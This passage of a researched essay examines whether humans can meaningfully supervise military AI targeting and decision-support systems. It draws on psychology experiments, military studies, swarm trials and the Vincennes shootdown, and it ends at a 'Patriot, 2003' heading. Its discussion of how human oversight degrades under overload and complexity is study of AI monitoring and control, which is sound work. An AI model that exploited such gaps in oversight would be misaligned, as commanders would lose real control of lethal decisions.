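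With more information, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. These differences may be due to chance, because 17% of 40 races is about seven winners, and luck could easily change that by two or three. According to the extract from Slovic's talk that Big Al (2020) posted in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, the handicappers often changed their rankings when they judged the same race twice, and they changed them more when they had more information.

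The handicappers did as well with five variables as with 40, which supports the reply that few variables matter, at least for human judges. They had put their best variables first, so each later batch had less to add. A statistical model might have extracted something from the other 35, so the study doesn't show that they were worthless. The handicappers' confidence may also have risen because they always saw the larger sets after the smaller ones, and people may feel surer of a race the fourth time they look at it.

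Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment has the same ambiguity. Thirty-two psychologists read a patient's case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about the patient after each one. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. In a 2007 experiment by Hall and colleagues, people even predicted basketball results less accurately when they had the teams' names as well as their statistics. But overload is not inevitable. *Consumer choice and information* (1983) found that untrained people could simplify quite complicated choices and ignore information they didn't want.

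Experts also misjudge which variables they use. In an experiment that the CIA chapter describes, stock market analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each factor. Researchers fitted a formula to the analysts' predictions. In this study and others like it, the formula described the experts' decisions better than the experts did. People overestimated the influence of minor factors and underestimated how far they relied on a few major ones. An officer could therefore sincerely report having weighed 30 facts after weighing only three. A log showing that the officer opened every page of the file would not show which facts influenced the decision.

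### Seeing how the model works

One response is to show the overseer how the model reaches its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

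Participants who had a model all saw its prediction and the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and distance from the subway. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and all eight for others. Half of each group saw the formula with its weights, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, while the other half saw a "black box" with no formula. Another group had no model.

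In the first experiment, 1,250 participants judged ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones, one of which had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone and set the price much too high. An alert overseer would notice and correct this.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although the model was more accurate than they were. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's error less than people who couldn't.

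The second odd apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had a model estimated its price more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than people who had no model. The model improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments but worsened them for this unusual one, and unusual cases are where an overseer is most needed.

The next three experiments looked for the cause:

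| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting large errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, nearer the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they heard of the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

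Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the strange layout because the formula's numbers absorbed their attention. The fourth experiment fits this explanation but isn't conclusive, because a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual would help anyone who had missed it, whatever the reason. The third experiment suggests a simple safeguard: having overseers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. But that experiment also shortened the training, so the change of order may not fully explain its result.

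The warning worked because the experimenters already knew which combination was odd. With many variables, almost every case is unusual in some respect, so if software warned about every oddity, its users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

A shorter formula, with fewer features, helped people predict the model but had no strong effect on whether they caught its mistakes. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) similarly found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

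### Following a longer explanation

People take longer to check a machine's recommendation when the explanation is longer. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked people to check recommendations of food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a list of rules, for example that an alien who is sad wants vegetables, and participants had to decide whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. Of 600 recruits, the researchers kept the 452 who passed the practice questions. Each extra line of rules added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to the time people took. Accuracy fell a little as the lists grew longer, but the trend was clear only in the medical version.

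A year later, much the same team ran a larger study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which recruited 900 people and kept 367. Besides checking recommendations, participants had to predict them and decide whether a recommendation would still hold if one fact changed. Each newly defined concept, such as a word that stands for a combination of other conditions, added about six seconds to response time, while each extra line added about one second. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy for lists of two to ten lines and one to five concepts.

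In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer "what if" questions than to make simple predictions, and they got more of them wrong. A supervisor has to ask such questions, for instance whether the program would still nominate the building if the report about the phone were false.

People in these studies coped with longer explanations by slowing down, which is evidence against the idea that complexity quickly makes supervision impossible. But they were told to put accuracy ahead of speed and had no deadline. An overseer with a fixed minute per case can't slow down and would probably make more mistakes, although neither study tested this. Lage and colleagues also excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, which probably raised the measured accuracy.

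The participants could also find every answer on the screen. They did not have to judge whether the rules were good for the aliens, so neither study tested how well people can supervise a machine's objective.

### When a person makes the machine less accurate

The experiments described so far each test one part of supervision. Others measure the final result by comparing a person who has a machine's help with the person and the machine each working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. A g of 0.5 means that one group scored half a standard deviation higher on average.

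People working with a machine did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54).

One research team in the pool gave people the same interface and an equally accurate machine for different tasks:

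| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. People who can barely spot a fake review have little basis for deciding which of the machine's judgments to reject. If they are right, supervising individual decisions helps least where the machine most outperforms people, and armed forces buy such machines because they outperform people.

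Newer systems have not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and code. As of 26 October 2026, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, and review takes time, much of it must concern models older than those in use now. Results were better when person and machine handled different parts of the task. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish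 causes.

Two features of the method make supervision look worse than it is. The standard of comparison is the higher of two measured scores, which is slightly inflated because luck helps to decide which score is higher. More importantly, an average score usually doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Suppose a machine nominates 100 buildings, 95 of them lawful targets, and an officer rejects three unlawful targets and eight lawful ones. This lowers the share of correct decisions from 95% to 90% but cuts unlawful strikes from five to two. Many commanders would accept that exchange, though a crew under missile attack might not.

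### What paid volunteers can't show

Many of these participants were crowdworkers, who are paid a dollar or two for short online tasks. They had no military training, no commander waiting for an answer and no lives depending on their answers. An officer has more knowledge and stronger reasons to take care, but may also be tired, frightened or under orders to keep up the pace. It isn't clear which differences matter more. The meta-analyses disagree about whether crowdworkers differ from other people. The 2024 one found no significant difference, but *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers gained less from AI, so the experiments may underestimate what trained users would gain.

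The numbers from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to military work. The figure of six seconds per concept, for example, comes from a task about alien diets on one website. The experiments are more useful for refuting general claims. The apartment with three bathrooms is a counterexample to the claim that showing a model's workings always helps people catch its errors. But the experiments can't show how often it fails to help in a headquarters, where several people discuss a case and the overseer may have used the same software for a year.

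### Experts who recognise patterns

An experienced officer could object that experts don't weigh individual variables at all. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With positions from real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were scattered randomly. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered each familiar group of pieces as one chunk. The study had only three players, and later work found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, but the main result has held up well.

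The psychologist Gary Klein extended the idea to decisions under pressure. He interviewed fire commanders about difficult fires and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised the type of fire, thought of a response that had worked on similar ones, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. If an officer recognises a dangerous nomination in the same way, the limit of four variables may not matter, because a single pattern can contain dozens of facts.

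The objection weakens what one can conclude from Halford's experiment, which deliberately prevented chunking. But chunking hides how the combined variables affect the result. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates this with speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads speed from a dial handles one variable instead of three, but the dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the distance or the time were different. Similarly, an officer who sees "a weapons store" in a cluster of lorries, guards and night-time deliveries has reduced many facts to one. The officer may not notice that the whole impression depends on the deliveries, and an enemy who knows the pattern can stage it.

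Klein's evidence also consists largely of what commanders said about their own thinking, and the stock market experiments give reason to be cautious about such reports. Slovic's handicappers were experts too, and they were no better at picking winners when given 35 more variables. Evidently, only some of the experts who feel their intuition is reliable are right.

### Regular conditions and prompt feedback

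Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, worked with Klein to find out when an expert's intuition can be trusted. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough for visible signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Feeling confident is not enough. Chess meets both conditions. Fires follow physical laws, and a commander soon sees whether the water is working. Handicappers get feedback within minutes, but even the experts in Slovic's study picked only 17% of winners, so the signs they relied on were weak.

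Some military tasks meet the conditions and others don't. A ballistic missile follows the laws of motion, and a simulator can show a trainee within seconds whether a judgement about its path was right. The CIA chapter gives assessing a division's combat readiness as an example of analysis with well-established rules. It contrasts this with the other extreme, where no tested theory identifies the important facts. Analysts working on those questions get little systematic feedback. Even when an event they predicted happens, they often can't tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave.

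Deciding whether a particular building shelters an enemy commander is nearer that second extreme. The signs depend on the enemy's habits, which the enemy can change on purpose. Feedback is slow because the evidence may be under rubble in territory nobody can reach. It is also one-sided, because an officer who approves a strike may eventually learn who was inside, but one who rejects it will often never find out whether that was a mistake. Officers can therefore become more confident over years of such work without becoming more accurate.

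An officer supervising a machine must also learn to sense when the machine is wrong, which is a different skill from knowing the battlefield. If the machine errs once in 10,000 recommendations and the officer reviews 100 a day, a real error appears about every 100 days, which gives the officer very little practice. Retraining the model may also change its typical mistakes before the officer has learned to recognise them. Instructors could plant false recommendations to provide more practice, but the officer would then learn to spot the kinds of error that instructors think of.

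## Experiments with military personnel supervising machines

Researchers also test military overseers by mixing false recommendations with good ones and counting how often soldiers or cadets follow the advice. Unlike the paid volunteers in other studies, these participants have military training, and they show less blind trust in machines than many critics of military AI expected. But the cases are simple and arrive one at a time. Separate trials in which one person directs many machines give some idea of how much work an overseer can handle.

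### Aircraft identification at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

Participants told the two air forces' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

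The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, reliance on AI advice varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer:

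| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. Only about half of those rounds had wrong advice, so the 3.9% understates the risk by about half. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice. It comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, in this case age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

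Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were far more prone to it than to automation bias. The results don't support this conclusion, because most of the cadets' apparent rejections of right advice were probably agreement. The advice would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, or 89%. But they classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and at that rate about 199 of the 258 first answers would already have matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

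The result for wrong advice is firmer, although its cause is unclear. The difference remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. This adjustment matters because the civilians got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the difference, though they say they can't prove this. Their regression gives this explanation little support, because knowledge and experience of AI had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

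Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. Civilians hardly responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were trusting a description unrelated to accuracy. Asking about testing is still sensible when one can't follow a machine's workings.

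Everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, which probably helped too. The apartment-price experiments pointed to the same safeguard. An officer who opens a file with the machine's recommendation already at the top doesn't have that protection.

### Approving strikes in Israel

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They published the results in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the July issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. It also says that explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations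 more thoughtfully.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

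This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine simply because it is a machine, but weaker evidence about whether they supervise it well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers approve 60 of 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 50 of the same 100 proposed by software. Their distrust has stopped ten strikes, but the approval rates don't show whether those strikes would have hit the wrong houses or destroyed missile launchers. Stopping them was good supervision in the first case and a serious mistake in the second. Officers can also approve fewer of a machine's proposals and still fail to reject the ones that are wrong.

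The same doubt applies to the effect of explanations. An explanation that makes people trust a machine as much as a human analyst is an improvement only if the machine is as reliable as the analyst. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its large errors. To find out whether explanations help officers supervise, researchers need to include strikes known to be mistaken and count how many the officers reject with and without the explanation.

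In a study for the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent gave them more explainable recommendations. However, people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who did not consider themselves experts were more likely to accept recommendations that looked different each time.

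### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a simpler aid, software that draws a box around an object on a screen and names it. In 2024 they showed video clips to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner who used a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared with a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and with a gun or a phone in the other. The trainee had about 20 seconds to shoot or hold fire, and the rules allowed shooting only after the trainee had positively identified hostile intent.

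Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. After the first 54 trainees, the team suspected that the clips were too clear for labels to matter, so it darkened and blurred them for the other 27. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no detectable effect.

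This doesn't prove that labels are harmless, because the experiment had so few trainees that it could have missed an effect large enough to cause deaths. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the fuller account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, includes a comparison with the blurred clips in which the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with wrong labels and 70% with no labels. Even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

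The trainees most needed help with the camera, which had an unusual shape. In clear clips with wrong labels, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle and 32% when the same stranger held the camera. Trainees would therefore have shot the stranger with the camera about two times in three. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the model estimates only the average effect of labels across all the clips in a series, not whether they helped more with the camera than with the rifle.

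Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. They base this on the clear clips, where 96.1% of decisions were right when the correct action was to hold fire, compared with 68.9% when it was to shoot. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. The figures are more consistent if 96.1% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, they fired in about 68% of the clips and were too quick to shoot.

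Trainees also judged how the labels had influenced them. When the clips were clear and the labels correct, they said in 51.8% of answers that the labels had no effect. When the clips were blurred, their most common answers were that correct labels had helped (37.7%) and that wrong ones had done harm (45.2%). The labels may therefore have mattered more when the clips were harder to see, although people are unreliable judges of what influences them. Trainees stayed confident even after wrong decisions, and they were more confident with the blurred clips than with the clear ones.

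The briefing had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, and many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The experiment is therefore a fair test of software that people already know to be unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about software that makes a mistake after months of being right.

### What senior officers say they trust

Attitudes are easier to study than behaviour, and they may influence which systems armed forces buy. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In this conjoint experiment, officers rated their trust in different versions of an imaginary new AI-enabled technology that the US Army used in a large war. The technology's features varied randomly between versions, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust. Officers used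 a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths at the highest level instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

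The number of civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Officers also preferred shared control to either full autonomy or fully manual operation. It made no significant difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries used it. Lushenko argues from this that officers don't defer to machines uncritically.

The officers judged nine features at once, more than participants weighed in the aircraft or video tasks. But they were rating descriptions, with no deadline and no recommendation to accept or reject. The survey also included the number of civilians killed, which an overseer learns only after a strike, if ever. An officer who strongly distrusts machines that kill civilians may still fail to recognise when a machine is about to kill civilians.

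### Why the results differ

The cadets sometimes followed bad advice, the Israeli personnel preferred human analysts and the Australian trainees seemed to ignore the machine. These findings look inconsistent partly because the experiments asked different questions:

| Experiment | Comparison | How participants could check the machine |
|---|---|---|
| West Point | Answers before and after advice | Compare the aircraft with a guide |
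| Israel | Strikes proposed by people and by software | Study the information supplied |
| Australia | Correct, wrong and no labels | Watch the video |
| War colleges | Trust in different imaginary systems | No real output to check |

People have less need for a machine's assessment when they can see the answer for themselves. This could explain why the labels had so little effect. It also makes the results a poor guide to targeting, because an officer who receives a nomination based on phone records and drone footage can't check it by looking at a picture for ten seconds.

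The machines in the West Point and Australian experiments also erred more often than any military would accept in a targeting system. Advice was wrong about half the time at West Point, and the Australian trainees saw many wrong labels. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varies. Frequent planted errors may therefore make participants more vigilant than they would be with an accurate machine. To test supervision of a machine that errs once in 1,000 recommendations, an experiment would have to show each participant thousands of correct ones.

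"Algorithm aversion" also had different meanings in the two studies. At West Point it meant not switching to correct advice, and in Israel it meant approving fewer strikes when software supplied the information. The term usually means rejecting correct advice that differs from one's own view, and neither result shows how often military overseers do that.

None of the behavioural experiments set out to test supervision in high dimensions. The aircraft in the cadet experiment had three features with two forms each, which allowed only eight kinds, few enough for a cadet to learn them all. The Australian clips varied three things, including the label. Such tasks show how people treat advice on problems they can understand, whereas the argument from complexity is about problems they can't. The participants also did not face a wartime volume of decisions. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes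 to complete the entire survey, and the Australians watched 12 clips, about four minutes of video.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for volume. A machine's neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without attention, and its interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it back on course. The number of machines that one person can handle, called fan-out, is

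fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 20 seconds. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to instruct 120 / 20 = 6 others, so the fan-out is 7.

This is an upper limit. Seven drones that each take 20 seconds fill the whole 140-second cycle and leave the operator no time to think, drink or deal with a surprise. If two drones need help at once, one has to wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula in 2008 by adding waiting time to interaction time:

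fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Drones wait for three reasons. Operators need a moment to remember what a drone was doing, drones queue while the operator is busy with others, and sometimes the operator doesn't notice that a drone needs help. If these delays add 10 seconds on average, fan-out falls to 120 / 30 + 1 = 5, and if they add 40 seconds, it falls to 3. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including waiting cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%. Failure to notice caused the most delay.

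The formula has a more serious weakness as a guide to supervision, because it takes the interaction time as given. An operator who glances at each drone for two seconds can handle 120 / 2 + 1 = 61 of them, which is safe only if two seconds are enough to spot a problem. Setting the interaction time for a strike requires measuring how long an officer needs to catch a bad nomination. The behavioural experiments could in principle supply that figure, but they used simpler decisions and either fixed time limits or none.

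### One commander and a hundred robots

Swarms avoid the limit by changing what the operator supervises. Between 2017 and 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a programme called OFFSET, in which teams sent large groups of small air and ground robots into mock towns. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team's system and its trials at five urban training ranges over four years. One of the later trials tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. The operator gave the swarm mission objectives instead of steering each vehicle.

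In "Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?", Julie Adams and colleagues studied another team's commander at the final exercise. They combined five components of workload into an estimate of the commander's total load. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions, so they concluded that a single human can supervise such a swarm.

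The fan-out formula helps explain how this is possible. An operator who can handle seven drones can also handle seven groups of 22, or 154 drones, provided that each group needs no more attention than a single drone. Grouping reduces complexity by leaving out detail. The operator learns that a group has surrounded a building but may not notice that one of its 22 drones has misclassified a doorway as a firing position.

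Completing the mission doesn't show whether the supervision was meaningful. A commander can finish a search on time without catching a robot's mistake, either because there was none or because it didn't affect the search. The workload study also followed a commander who was not under fire and who came from the team that developed the system. Someone who knows a system that well probably copes better than a newly trained soldier would.

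### Faster recommendations in Las Vegas

The US Air Force tests AI that assists air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The tests are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, reports that they are meant to make decisions faster and better. The Air Force held three of these exercises in 2025 and planned three more for 2026, starting in May.

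After the first Air Force DASH exercise, a colonel on the project said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the second exercise, software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it. Canada and Britain took part in the 2025 series, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the series as a significant step towards using AI in battle management.

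The exercises continued in 2026. In September, Henley (2026) described a two-week event in which a member of the US Space Force led a mixed crew that worked beside software developers. Henley concluded that help with data processing can significantly speed up the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

All these accounts of the exercises come from the service's own public affairs staff, apart from AFCEA's, which relies on the officers in charge. The speed figures are plausible, since software can list options faster than a crew. But more options also mean more to supervise. If the software writes 90 plans in seconds where a crew would have written three, reading them at one minute each takes an hour and a half. In practice the crew will read the few at the top of the list, so the objective the software uses to rank the plans determines which ones a person sees.

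A test of supervision would need a different measure. The organisers could hide a plan that breaks the rules of engagement near the top of the list, record how often crews choose it, and repeat the exercise with twice as many decisions per hour. If crews caught the bad plan just as often at the faster pace, the extra speed would not have weakened supervision.

### What overloaded overseers might do

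Andrew Hill, who co-wrote the argument about creative machine plans, and Stephen Gerras, his colleague at the US Army War College, expect the opposite. They compare future commanders to Lucy and Ethel in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolate has got past them and orders the belt to go faster.

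Hill and Gerras argue that more sensors, more autonomous weapons and closer links between them will produce faster and more complex decisions. They expect a bottleneck wherever a person has to approve something, with each delay making the decisions behind it more outdated. The people at the bottleneck can't get more time, so they will ask for help, give up or improvise. Hill and Gerras think help will be scarce because everyone will be overloaded at once, and giving up goes against military culture. They therefore expect improvisation, and give three examples.

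Overseers may bundle decisions, approving 40 recommendations as one package without knowing what each contains. They may defer to the machine and skip the required checks. Or they may change its settings without permission, for example by lowering the priority of some decisions, extending deadlines, asking for shorter summaries or letting the software decide more cases alone. In each case a human is still officially in the loop, and that person's superiors may not know that anything has changed.

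Hill and Gerras add that such shortcuts spread risk. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small errors can grow into disasters in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. An officer who extends a deadline to clear one queue may send outdated targets to an artillery unit unaware of the change.

Elementary queueing theory supports the claim about bottlenecks. Suppose an officer needs one minute on average to review a nomination, so the limit is 60 an hour. With random arrivals and the usual assumption about how review times vary, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (60 − arrivals per hour) hours:

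| Nominations per hour | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 10 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| More than 60 | Keeps growing |

Delays become serious well before the officer reaches the limit. But if two officers split 59 nominations an hour evenly, each would receive about 30, and the average time in the table would fall from an hour to about two minutes. Adding staff can keep up with a growing number of actual cases, as long as the force has enough trained people, but not with the exponential growth in possible ones.

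Overseers can also sometimes slow the pace of decisions. A crew defending a ship can't control when missiles arrive, but a headquarters selecting buildings to bomb can often choose when to act. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. In Shereshevsky's example, a traditional process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. The force can leave some of those targets in the queue, so a commander who tries to act on every nomination is choosing to work at the system's pace.

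Evidence for the three predicted shortcuts is uneven. In swarm trials, bundling worked for controlling many machines, but the designers planned the bundles and the commander knew about them. The trials measured workload and completed missions, not how much the commander failed to notice. Improvised bundles could be worse, because a tired officer may combine unrelated cases that happened to arrive together.

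The laboratory results so far weigh against Hill and Gerras's prediction of deference. The cadets usually kept a right answer despite wrong advice, and the Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts. However, those participants had no backlog, and the prediction is about people who do. Hill and Gerras support it by quoting a user of the Israeli targeting system Lavender who reported spending 20 seconds on each target. This testimony describes real pressure but has no comparison group. An experiment could test the prediction directly by giving similar officers the same target nominations, some of them false, at 10 an hour and at 100 an hour.

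The prediction about settings is the least tested, because the cadets and the Australian trainees could accept or ignore the machine but could not change its settings. An exercise like DASH could test it with little extra work, since software can record each change to the settings and how many decisions were waiting at the time. If crews raise the level of automation whenever more than 20 decisions are waiting, their commanders would at least know when the machine starts making decisions on its own.

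## Evidence from systems used in war

The experiments with cadets and trainees had no backlog, no enemy and no machine that people had come to trust over months. War has all three, but its records are much poorer. Four systems have enough public records to compare what the machine showed, what its overseers could check and how quickly, what went wrong, and whether too many variables caused it. They are a cruiser's air-defence system, the Patriot missile, Israel's targeting software in Gaza and the American Maven Smart System in Iran.

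### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, which combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared.

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew took it for a fighter diving to attack. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first gave the public much the same picture. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* sets Crowe's account beside the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry:

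| | First official account | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Path | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside it |

The Vincennes' crew misread data that the computer had right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, though people often describe this as the crew overriding the computer. The large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to call up the number and compare successive readings to tell a climb from a dive. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) reports that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles hit the aircraft nine miles away, a distance it would have covered in 72 seconds at 450 mph.

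A steady climb by itself counted strongly against an attack, so the number of variables was not the problem. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. Once someone had called the aircraft a fighter, the crew took later readings as confirmation. The Pentagon's response fits this diagnosis. It disciplined nobody, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and to test Aegis operators psychologically for combat.

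### Patriot, 2003

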